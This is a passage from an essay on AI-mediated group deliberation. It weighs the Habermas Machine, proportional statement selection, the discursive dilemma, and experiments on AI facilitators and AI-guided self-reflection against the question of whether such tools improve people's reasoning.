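A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), defines that share as a number of words. If ten people share a 100-word list of statements, each in effect controls ten words, so a 30-word statement needs three supporters. The procedure first looks for statements that people would rate at the highest level. When one has enough supporters for its length, the procedure adds it to the list and sets aside the people it represents. It then repeats this with the remaining people, gradually accepting lower ratings. If nine people hold one view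 and the tenth holds the opposite, the majority view should get nine-tenths of the space.

This is a precise guarantee of representation, and Boehmer and colleagues prove that an approximate version holds even when the model's predictions are somewhat wrong. But it does not cover the quality of the views. If three of the ten people hold a view because of a factual mistake, they are still entitled to 30 words. Boehmer and colleagues also tested their system on drug reviews. The system needs only texts that express people's opinions, so their writers do not have to take part in anything. It is hard to say that such a system extends the reviewers' judgement, though a patient might learn something from the resulting list.

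The proportional method doesn't necessarily produce statements that people like more, either. Revel and Pénigaud report that participants in the original study liked statements from a simple prompt about as much as those from the full method. The case for the method is that it represents groups fairly.

Revel and Pénigaud judge these tools by two criteria. A tool meets the "mirror" criterion if it gives a group a reasonable picture of itself, and the "reflective" criterion if it leads people to examine their views in the light of conflicting values. They conclude that all the methods they reviewed meet the first criterion but few meet the second, because most ask participants to reflect very little or not at all. They call voting on other people's comments on Polis "minimally reflective". The Habermas Machine does somewhat better, since its participants criticise a draft and can update their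 views.

### When majorities contradict one another

Even if everyone in a group reasons well, combining their views can produce a position that contradicts itself. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where each condition for liability can have the support of a majority of judges even though most of the judges find the defendant not liable.

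List and Pettit give the example of three employees who own their company. They must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the guard work? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
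| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee's views are consistent, but the majority view is inconsistent because majorities accept each of the three conditions and reject the conclusion that follows from them. The employees keep their pay rise if they vote on the conclusion, but if they vote on the conditions and let the conclusion follow, they buy a guard that none of them wanted to pay for.

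List and Pettit prove that this problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider rules that accept any combination of consistent individual views, treat everyone equally, and settle every question by the same method, using only people's answers to that question. No such rule can guarantee that the group's judgements are complete and consistent and include everything they imply.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the Habermas Machine, which ranks whole texts and does not vote on one claim at a time. If the drafts are coherent, the winner will be too. But the employees' case suggests a different problem. All three reject the sacrifice, each for a reason the other two think is false. A draft that included the claim that the guard wouldn't work would put off employees 2 and 3, and the other two reasons would be just as unpopular. None of them would object to a draft containing only "we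 do not want to give up the pay rise". A system that searches for the most acceptable text may therefore do best by leaving the reasons out.

This is an inference from the example, but Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk. They warn that optimising for endorsement in very large groups might lead to short, bland statements, although the statements in their small groups were informative. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related objection by Volpe, who draws on the machine's namesake, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Volpe reads Habermas as treating consensus as a precondition for the kind of discussion that deliberation requires, rather than as the goal of deliberation.

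If the employees deliberated, they would probably look at where they disagree. Employee 1 rejects the sacrifice only because they believe the guard wouldn't work, and both colleagues think it would. An electrician could tell them who is right. If the guard works, employee 1 should support the sacrifice, and the group would have learned something that counting its existing views couldn't reveal.

List and Pettit consider this kind of discussion as one way out of the dilemma, though they note doubts about whether it brings people's views closer. Majority voting can also give consistent results without full agreement. With an odd number of people, it does so if they can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. A group can also let one person decide, or vote only on certain questions and derive its other answers from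 the results.

### What the text generator adds

The argument so far covers how these systems choose among statements, but a person or a model has to write those statements first. In the Habermas Machine, the larger model reads the reasons in participants' paragraphs and can write something that none of them wrote, which a voting rule cannot do. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say that common ground often involves new ways of framing an issue that go beyond simply aggregating the original opinions.

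The explainer *habermas machine* describes an example from the 2024 study's supplementary materials in which five people considered whether voting should be compulsory. The winning first statement acknowledged some benefits of compulsory voting but mainly opposed it. It also suggested that the government invest in voluntary ways of raising turnout, which no participant had proposed. For someone who supports compulsory voting because turnout is low, this separates the goal of higher turnout from the means of compulsion. That is more than a count of opinions, and a thoughtful participant might have made the same suggestion in a discussion.

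The same example weakens the claim that the simulated election is mainly responsible for the machine's results. The session compared several versions of the machine, and after writing their criticisms, the participants chose a statement from a version without the election. But this was only one session, and the revised drafts differed only in minor details.

The machine can add new content without dealing with the reasons people gave. Bakker and colleagues print a randomly chosen statement that the machine wrote from three people's opinions on whether to lower speed limits. One person wanted lower limits because fast driving increases pollution, causes more deaths and hardly shortens journeys. The other two were mostly content with the current limits, though one wanted lower limits in some built-up areas. The machine wrote that the limits are appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter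 in places such as around schools, and that people need more education about the effects of driving too fast, including pollution.

None of the three had mentioned education. The statement keeps the first person's point about pollution but uses it to support an information campaign instead of lower limits. If fast driving pollutes as much as that person believes, that is a reason to lower the limits, and the statement does not address that argument. The result may be a sensible compromise, but it does not resolve the disagreement. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026) argues more broadly that automated summaries of public input are never neutral, since each one determines what stays visible.

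Bakker and colleagues showed that their model responds to the particular people in a group rather than just writing statements that anyone would like. They secretly left some participants' opinions out of the model's input. On a seven-point scale, those participants agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less than the participants whose opinions were included, although both groups rated the statements' quality similarly. But leaving out an opinion removes both the person's position and their reasons, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two the model was using.

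Tessler and colleagues measured how far each statement agreed or disagreed with the proposal. In 96% of cases, the group statement fell within the range of the members' own opinions. Critics could take this as a sign of averaging, and Tessler and colleagues themselves describe the statements as compromises. However, a scale from disagreement to agreement would miss new ideas, such as raising turnout without making voting compulsory, so the figure cannot settle whether the machine contributes any.

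The selection step also limits what the text generator can contribute. Suppose one of the 16 drafts on the voting age points out that Austria lets people vote at 16, which contradicts what all five participants wrote. The reward model predicts each person's ranking from their existing opinion, so it might place this draft near the bottom, and the participants would never see it. But the model learned from rankings that people made after reading the drafts, so if good arguments often won readers over, it could have learned to predict that too. Researchers could test this by giving the model pairs of drafts that reach the same conclusion, one with a sound reason and one with an unsound reason, and checking which it scores higher.

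The text generator can produce new proposals, so the strictest version of the critics' claim, that the system only combines what people put in, is wrong. This is weaker evidence against the claim that the system leaves people's reasoning unchanged. A new proposal, such as one for turnout campaigns, can give participants something to think about, but the system does not establish whether such campaigns work, and participants can accept the proposal without finding out.

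Any improvement in reasoning would then have to come from the participants, as they read the drafts and write their criticisms. Palomo Hernández argues that the machine treats preferences as formed outside the process, but accepts that it might encourage people to reflect on their own. In his view, private reflection on a text that an algorithm has optimised for support is no substitute for giving and answering reasons in public.

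## The case that AI mediation extends a group's deliberation

Supporters of AI mediation can accept that a voting rule picks the statements and still reject the critics' conclusion, because they look for improvement in the group rather than in each member. Five people might each think sensibly about the voting age and still deliberate badly together if one dominates the discussion and another keeps quiet to avoid an argument. If a mediator helps them find a position all five can accept, and some change their minds along the way, then on this view it has extended the group's capacity to reason together, even if no member reasons better alone.

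### What the designers took from Habermas

Tessler and colleagues credit Habermas with the idea that rational people who deliberate under idealised conditions will come to agree. Real meetings fall short of those conditions because some people speak more than others, some adopt extreme positions to shift the result towards their own view, and loyalty to one's own side can harden opinions.

The Habermas Machine adapts caucus mediation, in which a human mediator meets each party privately and then proposes something that all of them might accept. In the machine's version, everyone gets the same few minutes to write, each person's ranking has equal weight, and nobody has to defend a view in front of the others.

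The goal is also more modest than full agreement. Tessler and colleagues use "common ground" to mean shared information that everyone accepts as a basis for later proposals. Tessler, Evans and colleagues add that a statement could record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give the group an agenda for its next meeting.

Palomo Hernández thinks the designers have misread Habermas. Like Volpe, he considers openness to agreement a condition of deliberation, not its goal, and he notes that Habermas called consensus "unattainable" in 2022. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but raises doubts about the nature of machine-generated agreement. A statement that records disagreement would meet part of this criticism. However, Tessler and colleagues trained the machine to write statements people will endorse, so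 it will report disagreement only if people tend to endorse statements that include it.

### The machine against human mediators

The research involved 5,734 people in the UK, including those whose answers trained the machine. Tessler and colleagues collected the data in 2023 and registered their sample sizes and main analyses in advance.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one randomly chosen member of each group the mediator. The mediators were trained to write group statements and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay if the group preferred what they wrote. For each question, the other members saw one statement from the machine and one from the mediator, with no round of criticism. They preferred the machine's statements by 56% to 44%.

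The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and participants rated longer statements more highly. But participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers controlled for length. A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less illogical. Its ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

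So the machine did somewhat better than motivated amateurs at a task that people find hard. The experiment did not test professional facilitators, who might also have used the time to ask questions. In an exploratory analysis, members' views converged by a similar amount when the human's statement won, which suggests that private mediation may bring people together whether a human or a machine does it. This is compatible with the supporters' case, because Tessler and colleagues value the machine mainly for its speed and its potential to serve large groups. It writes a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

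### What criticism adds

The 64 to 68% preference for revised statements comes from the main experiments, which involved 1,692 people in three sets of groups. People may prefer a later version simply because they have put more effort into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms as before, but some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that had not received them. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that drew on their criticisms, and the difference remained after controlling for length.

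The best evidence that the process responds to what people say during it is that the revised statements gave more weight to minority views. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place every opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement, and estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave them a weight of 29%. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 36%. The researchers suggest that the first draft appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the objectors.

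In this experiment, the losing side's objections changed the text, and the group as a whole liked the new text better. In an ordinary vote, those objections would have had no effect on the result. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which assesses how democratic AI decision processes are, credits these rounds of criticism with encouraging people to move beyond surface-level opinions. A critic could still say that a written objection is just more information about what someone will accept. The experiment compared outcomes with and without the criticisms, so it cannot show whether a well-reasoned objection changes the text more than a poor one.

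### How positions moved

Participants rated their agreement with each proposal before and after a session of about an hour, in which they discussed three questions. Group agreement, an index of how one-sided a group is, rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main sets of groups. The index rises by 40 points when one person in a group of five moves from the minority to the majority, so an average rise of eight points is roughly equivalent to one person doing so in every fifth group. In the first set, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

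The groups could have converged simply because members learned what the others thought. To test this, Tessler and colleagues had 372 people read and rate one another's opinions, with no group statement. Agreement in these groups fell by half a point, which was not a statistically significant change, but the difference from the mediated groups was significant. The paper's summary says these participants "directly exchanged views, unmediated", but they could not ask questions or answer objections. The experiments therefore show that mediated groups converged more than groups that only read and rated opinions, but they never compared mediation with conversation.

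Participants reported no change in their own position in 60.3% of cases and said they had moved closer to the group in 30.1%. The more strongly someone endorsed the final statement, the more their later position reflected the other members' initial views. Tessler and colleagues think this suggests that a good statement allowed people to shift, although social pressure or a wish to be consistent might produce the same pattern.

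The original majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, but the minority also grew in 20 to 26%. If people had simply been joining the larger side, minorities should have grown less often than this. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority also did not move towards it any more than other groups did.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

The most ambitious experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits people for such assemblies, found 200 participants who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week for three weeks. Every group discussed the same nine questions, which the researchers chose from topics that earlier participants had rated important. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which reuses the assembly's data,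 notes that each group ranked four candidate statements before the criticisms and four afterwards.

Group agreement rose again. All the groups had the same nine questions, so Tessler and colleagues could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions.

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
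| Change asylum policy to make it easier to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to universal free childcare from birth grew from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) reports that Tessler said at a 2025 event that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected.

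On the Habermasian view, these common shifts matter more than the convergence within each group. People in one group may come to agree for many reasons, but the groups had no contact with one another, so if their views moved the same way, perhaps the same considerations persuaded them. Support for a more open asylum policy rose from fewer than two in five participants to half, so they were not just joining the side that was already ahead.

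The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for convergence within groups. The analysis was exploratory, and only the shifts on prisons and asylum were statistically strong. With nine separate tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 37% chance that at least one will look significant by chance. The groups also used the same machine, which could have pushed them all in the same direction. Tessler and colleagues tested for this and found no significant link between how far a group's statements leaned towards a proposal and how far its members moved. But the assembly had no comparison group without the machine, so we can't tell how much people would have moved just by thinking about the questions for three weeks.

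### Newer models and later experiments

Tessler and colleagues built the system behind these results on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model from 2022. They used a version with 70 billion parameters to write statements and one with 1.4 billion to predict rankings. Their system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model that they gave instructions but no special training. They expect that giving a larger model the same training would improve the results further. A current model might write better statements and catch factual errors, but it might also be more persuasive, so the 2023 data are a poor guide to how mediation would now affect people's opinions.

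No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments. The closest follow-up, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), also comes from Google DeepMind and tests something different. In groups of three, 879 people held five-minute text discussions about how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 in real donations at stake. In the larger of two studies, each group had one discussion without AI, one with an AI facilitator that summarised what people said, and one with a facilitator that asked questions and stepped in when, for example, people agreed without giving reasons.

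Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but there was little room for improvement because the typical group already scored about 91 on a scale from 0 to 100 after its first discussion. Participants nonetheless preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but differences in how often people spoke did not shrink, and people sent slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present. One participant said the questions "prompted us to think deeper". Although counting words is a crude way to measure reasoning, it does not support that impression, since people used words such as "because" and "therefore" about as often with the questioning facilitator as with the summarising one.

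The facilitators also shifted money away from the Global Fund for Women. Groups gave it 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator and 3.8 points less with the summarising one than they did without AI. Parisi and colleagues found in the transcripts that facilitators often repeated unusual proposals, which may have made those proposals seem more legitimate. Their study shows that people can like a mediated process and feel heard in it when their discussion has not measurably improved, so the preferences of Tessler and colleagues' participants are not enough to show better deliberation. It doesn't refute the 2024 results, though, because a facilitator in a live chat works differently from a mediator that drafts statements.

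Researchers could run many more experiments if AI models could stand in for participants. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested this with 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle. Each participant got an AI counterpart that began with that person's original answer. The AI groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 to 44 percentage points in two sensitivity analyses that Shao ran after unblinding the data. When Shao altered the puzzle so that models could not rely on a memorised solution, the groups using reasoning models agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers. This is a concern for *Habermolt*, which proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because agreement among the representatives might not mean that the people they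 represent would agree.

### Merging statements from many tables

The evidence so far comes from groups of about five, which a human mediator can also handle. Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose merging statements level by level to reach far larger groups without producing bland statements. They imagine 1,000 residents discussing a local issue at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. A resident could look up the statement at any level and see where the final text came from.

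Tessler, Evans and colleagues introduce this tree while discussing how to break up the job of supervising a mediator. It resembles the tree of subquestions in iterated amplification, but the two trees divide different things.

| | Merging statements | Decomposing a question |
|---|---|---|
| Divides | The people | The question |
| Bottom level | One person's opinion on the whole question | A small question that someone can answer |
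| Combining step | Finding a text that those below would accept | Judging what the partial answers imply |
| A larger tree covers | More people | Harder questions |

The difference matters when people share a mistake. If nearly all 1,000 residents believe that no country lets 16-year-olds vote, nearly all 100 tables will start from that belief, and it can pass through every merge. A decomposition would treat the belief as a separate question, which one correct answer about Austria would settle. But decomposition relies on one overseer's sense of what is fair or important, while merging draws on 1,000 people's. A system could use both trees, first splitting the question to establish the facts, then dividing people into groups to decide what to do about them.

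Working in small groups has some theoretical support. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025) models what small discussions produce and proves that combining their outcomes can find a better option for society than combining the votes of people who never interacted. But the model assumes that group members improve on their separate votes by deliberating, and whether they do so with the Habermas Machine is in dispute.

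Merging also carries a risk that small groups don't face, because minority views can be lost at each level. If each statement followed the majority below it, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters could determine the final text. Those 216 people are less than 22% of the residents. The Habermas Machine should do better because it writes compromises. But *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and had another 4,500 people assess AI summaries of them, found that the summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. Even if each level loses only a little of the minority's view, three levels could lose most of it.

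In the 2024 experiments, minorities got their extra weight from the round of criticism. Tessler, Evans and colleagues do not specify who would criticise a draft on behalf of a whole table once the process moves up a level, and they say the scheme still needs testing.

### Using AI to check the mediator

With 1,000 opinions, people also need a way to check whether the mediator has summarised them faithfully. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point to two earlier results. In one, AI-written criticisms helped people find more flaws in summaries. In the other, a version of GPT-3 that could read only about 1,500 words at a time summarised whole books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries. They also suggest letting AI systems criticise one another's criticisms, or hold a full debate.

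These methods suit this task better than they suit the question of the voting age, because whether a statement reflects what people wrote is largely a matter of fact. A critic can challenge the mediator to produce the paragraph behind a demand that nobody made, or can itself produce a paragraph whose view the draft left out. Even a dispute over numbers might be manageable. Suppose the mediator reports that 300 residents want votes at 16 and the critic thinks this is too many. They could repeatedly split the opinions in half, as in the example of counting prime numbers, and after about ten splits a human would need to read only one paragraph.

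This would be amplification in the alignment researchers' sense because the overseer, an official or an auditor, could reliably judge a summary of far more text than they could read. The residents would get a more trustworthy statement, but their own reasoning would not improve.

### Participants never meet

Many critics think the process leaves out the main part of deliberation. In *Computation and Deliberation*, on BLOG@CACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, asks readers to imagine people in isolated pods who make policy by interacting only with the machine. He argues that disagreements and emotional reactions between people are useful because they help people understand the values behind one another's positions. He also objects that the 2024 experiments did not measure trust, empathy or respect, so nobody knows whether participants came to understand their opponents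 or just found wording that suited both sides. Palomo Hernández adds that participants only write twice and evaluate twice, and never have to justify themselves to one another.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that AI mediation loses some contact between participants, but they see compensations. People may be franker in private, and nobody can dominate the discussion. In surveys after the experiments, participants usually felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pressured to adopt a view. Many said they had learned about the issue and about other people's opinions. The researchers add that a policy affects many people who could never attend a meeting, and that a process that includes thousands of them may be worth some loss of contact. They say it is an open empirical question whether good proposals depend on trust between participants.

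Given Parisi and colleagues' findings on perceived inclusion, the surveys are weak support. The argument about scale is better, but it justifies a trade-off and does not show that private writing is as good as conversation. At the event The GovLab reported on, the political philosopher José Luis Martí asked whether the machine helps people reach agreement through argument or simply aggregates and refines the common ground they already have. Tessler suggested combining AI with traditional discussion and called the approach "minimally deliberative", which is a fair description of what the experiments support. Participants respond to a text that reflects other people's views, and their responses change the text, but they never learn who objected to their position or get to answer them.

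### No new evidence enters

The virtual assembly left out the stage at which a citizens' assembly hears from experts, so the groups had only what they already knew about prisons or asylum and what they picked up from the statements. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to ill-informed statements, but reply that other democratic processes share this weakness and that the machine should be one part of a larger process.

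Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that, before the group stage, an AI assistant could also help each person learn about the issue and test their assumptions, or coach people who find it hard to put their views into words. They warn that this one-to-one help could become manipulation. The proposal is sensible, but any gain in knowledge would then come from the assistant or the experts, and only the group's use of that knowledge could be credited to mediation.

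Mediation alone could leave a group better informed by spreading facts that only one member knows. If one of the five participants writes in her paragraph that Austria lets people vote at 16, the machine can include that fact in a draft for the other four to read. Individuals cannot pool knowledge this way on their own, so such pooling would be strong evidence for the supporters' view. However, the main results concern positions and preferences, and they do not show whether facts known to one member reached the rest.

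### The process stops after one revision

Tessler, Evans and colleagues say that criticism and revision could continue for more rounds, but their experiments ended after one. In *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025), other researchers had three language models each keep making proposals and taking feedback until the participants agreed. This usually took three rounds or fewer, and occasionally four or five. Participants often agreed to ChatGPT 4.0's first proposal, before anyone had given feedback.

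That result does little to answer the objection. A process that stops as soon as people agree will stop earliest where there was least to discuss, and it cannot show how a sixth round would have affected anyone's reasoning. A group that keeps deliberating after it agrees might find a reason to change its mind, but a system built to find agreement would have stopped by then.

### Applying the four tests

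Supporters say the machine extends the group's judgement. The group also has the final say, since its members rank the drafts and criticise the winner. But a group's opinion on a question such as how much political knowledge a voter needs is only what its members think and work out together. The supporters' claim therefore has to rest on things the members do jointly, such as sharing facts, answering objections and settling on a text. The experiments give good evidence of settling on a text, some of answering objections and very little of sharing facts.

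The text gets better by standards that participants accept. They prefer the revision, and the outside panel's ratings suggest that clarity and logic are part of the machine's advantage over human mediators. A better text doesn't necessarily mean that the group's answer is better supported. Different groups shifted in the same direction on prisons and asylum, which fits with their answers being better supported, but groups can all move in the same direction and still be wrong.

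Participants can follow the final text but not the steps that produced it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* concludes from the published criticisms that endorsement is not enough and people must also be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing people the machine's predictions of their preferences and letting them correct the errors, which would partly meet this requirement. The version that produced the 2024 results had no such feature.

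On the test of further rounds, the machine's training is closer to iterated amplification than its use is. Over successive rounds of data collection, people rated the machine's statements, the researchers trained it on those that scored well, and later groups received better ones. Each stage therefore started from a higher level than the last, as in Christiano and colleagues' scheme. But the improvement was in the machine's skill at writing statements that people like. The later groups consisted of new people, who began thinking about the voting age from the same starting point as the earlier groups.

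## The case that the individual's reflection must come first

The third position starts from the claim that thinking improves within individuals. On this view, a group's judgement improves only if some of its members reconsider their views, and a text they all accept is poor evidence that they did. AI should therefore help people examine their own views and leave them to reach any agreement themselves. In the voting-age example, an AI system would spend the 15 minutes asking each of the five participants what they know about 16-year-olds, what they are only assuming, and how somebody on the other side might reason. It would not have to write a group statement.

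### Deliberation within

In a 2000 article, the political philosopher Robert Goodin used the term "deliberation within" for what a person does when they take in new information, weigh considerations and imagine how the question looks to somebody else. All of this can happen before anyone speaks at a meeting.

The evidence came from a citizens' jury, in which a small group of ordinary people spends several days on a policy question. The jury met for four days in January 2000 to consider the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through World Heritage rainforest in Far North Queensland, as Niemeyer describes in *Deliberation in the wilderness*. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Goodin and Niemeyer found that the jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. They argue that jurors deliberated a good deal within their own minds during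 the information phase, and that theorists of deliberative democracy had put too much weight on talk.

One jury can't establish that. The jurors were learning facts and reflecting on them at the same time, so the change could have come from either. The information phase also came first, when opinions had the most room to change. Goodin and Niemeyer measured how far attitudes moved, not whether the jurors' views about the road became better supported.

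### Why thinking alone may entrench a view

In *"Talking it Out"*, Landemore and Mercier (2010) argue mainly against Goodin and Niemeyer's claim. They rely on the argumentative theory of reasoning, the psychological theory that people reason mainly to convince others and to judge others' attempts to convince them. Someone who opposes letting 16-year-olds vote and thinks about it alone will tend to come up with more reasons against it. Nobody is there to object, so the weak reasons survive along with the strong ones, and the person may finish more certain than before.

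The same bias does less harm in a mixed group, where each side makes a one-sided case and the other side points out its flaws. Mercier and Landemore (2012), in *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, therefore predict that groups will reason better than individuals when they discuss diverse opinions. Diversity matters because groups of like-minded people often become more extreme as they talk, a tendency known as the law of group polarization. Landemore and Mercier (2012), in *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, treat this tendency as a second major objection that defenders of deliberation have to answer.

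Niemeyer later moved some way towards this view. In *How Deliberation Happens*, he and his co-authors endorse another theorist's remark that humans are poor reasoners alone but not in groups. This does not contradict the jury result, since people might change their minds mostly in private and still reason badly there. But anyone who wants individual reflection to come first has to explain what would guard against that bad reasoning.

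### The AI reflector

Revel and Pénigaud propose giving people who are thinking alone something to talk to. They judge existing tools by two criteria, which apply to different stages. The mirror criterion applies to the summary, because people need to recognise themselves in a picture of the public if they are to govern themselves. The reflective criterion applies to the judgements that go into the summary, which people should have examined first. A tool can meet either criterion without the other. For example, a faithful summary of five hasty paragraphs on the voting age would meet the mirror criterion but fail the reflective one.

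The AI reflector that Revel and Pénigaud propose has two steps. First, each person writes an open-ended answer in private, and a language model prompts them to reflect on it. The model may also offer arguments, testimonies and contrary facts, either when they seem useful or when the person asks. Second, a language model summarises everybody's considered answers, including the points on which they cannot be reconciled. Revel and Pénigaud would like the model to do this without first predicting how each person would rate each candidate statement. They hope such a summary could preserve the reasons and emotions behind people's views, which a table of predicted scores leaves out.

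They acknowledge that the AI reflector is not interpretable, whereas they rate polls and Polis as interpretable and the Habermas Machine as somewhat interpretable. Nobody could verify that the model had given every contribution equal attention. Partly for that reason, they want the summaries to inform public debate but never to bind anyone. They also concede that, unlike the members of a citizens' assembly, people who reflect separately don't form a group with a shared purpose. The reflector, they write, offers internal deliberation, not mutual persuasion.

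### Finding agreement and generating it

If people have done their own thinking, an AI system could still help them see where they agree. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that a system supports human deliberation when it discovers agreement among positions people have written themselves, but risks replacing that deliberation when it generates a statement for them to agree on.

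Suppose four of the five participants mention in passing that schools should teach more about politics. Software that pointed this out would be finding an existing agreement. If the software instead drafted a proposal to allow voting at 16 in local elections once schools teach more politics, and none of the five had written that, they would be agreeing to a new position that came from the software. Enríquez and colleagues worry that a system that produces agreement without deliberation also skips the civic learning that makes agreement worth having.

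The distinction between finding agreement and generating it is harder to draw in practice, and it is a better guide to who wrote the agreement than to whether anyone's judgement improved. Enríquez and colleagues cite the Habermas Machine as an example of AI that identifies areas of agreement, although it writes the statements itself. A human chair who suggests a compromise is also generating agreement, and the members may think hard before accepting it. Nor does finding agreement make anyone reason better about the voting age. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that people correct mistaken beliefs about their opponents when they see an accurate picture of what others think. That is useful, but it improves their knowledge of other people's opinions rather than their reasoning about the issue.

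In a 2025 experiment by Enríquez, a language model asked people to spell out the arguments for their own position and added no outside information. Participants' positions became less extreme, and they felt as much in control as people in the other conditions. The change came from taking others' perspectives more seriously, not from better arguments. Because a moderate position isn't always better, the result doesn't show whether participants reasoned more soundly.

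### An experiment with 391 groups

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the position so far. Revel is one of its senior authors, so the test was run by people with a stake in the idea. The paper tests only the first step of the AI reflector, the questioning, and leaves out the summary.

The researchers recruited Americans online and assigned each to one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work, volunteer or study to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public. Everyone read a short neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. For the next seven minutes, one arm of the experiment talked to an AI chatbot, another wrote answers to three questions without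 help, and the third watched an unrelated video. Participants then rated the policy again and joined two others from the same arm for a ten-minute text discussion without AI. The study was completed by 1,173 people in 391 groups.

Both reflection arms received the same three questions: What is your view, and what is the main consideration behind it? What do you know, what don't you know, and what might you be assuming? How might someone with a different view argue? The chatbot could follow up on the answers. Its instructions limited it to two or three sentences at a time and prohibited persuasion, praise and criticism. It could introduce a competing consideration but not a string of objections, which might make people defensive. It could also ask how the policy would work in practice, step by step. This technique comes from Fernbach and colleagues (2013), who found that when people try to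 explain how a policy works, they often discover that they understand it less well than they thought, and their views then become less extreme.

One participant told the chatbot that people who want help from the government should contribute to society. When they later said that health is the greatest source of wealth, the chatbot asked how that fitted with their principle, since people may need to be healthy to work. The participant replied that the question seemed "somewhat circular", but in the group discussion they granted that the rule could be unfair to people with health problems, and their agreement with it fell from 5 to 4. Another participant opposed facial recognition as strongly at the end as at the beginning, but now weighed its use in finding missing people against the lack of consent. Li and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, and they show what improvement could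 look like with or without a change of mind.

The main outcome was the quality of the group discussions. Li and colleagues report the differences as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much groups vary:

d = (average of one arm − average of the other) / standard deviation

Groups whose members had talked to the chatbot scored higher than groups whose members had watched the video (d = 0.31) or written alone (d = 0.27). Writing alone made no detectable difference compared with the video (d = 0.05). The 0.31 effect is modest, with about 62% of the chatbot groups scoring above the median video group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

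The gain was larger in the 303 groups that included both supporters and opponents of the policy (d = 0.38 against the video). In the 88 groups without opposing views, the arms did not differ, and members in both arms became more extreme as they talked. Mercier and Landemore would expect this. Preparation helped people deal with disagreement but did not make up for its absence.

### What the quality score measures

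An AI model, rather than human readers, judged the quality of most of the discussions. It scored each of roughly 8,000 relevant messages on the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed for parliamentary debates from Habermas's discourse ethics. A message earns points for giving a reason for a demand, responding to others, acknowledging counter-arguments and looking for common ground. A false claim with two complete justifications can therefore score much higher than a bare "I'm against it".

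Li and colleagues used the same model, a version of Google's Gemma, as both chatbot and judge, and a model might give higher scores to the kind of argument it steers people towards. To check this, they had a second Google model rescore all the messages, and the two sets of group scores correlated at 0.88. They also had three people score each of 108 messages. On the 89 that both the people and the model rated relevant, their total scores correlated at 0.70, which is good for such a subjective task. Agreement was weaker on respect for counter-arguments (0.49) and close to zero on respect for the groups a policy affects (0.05), partly because most messages received the same score on that item.

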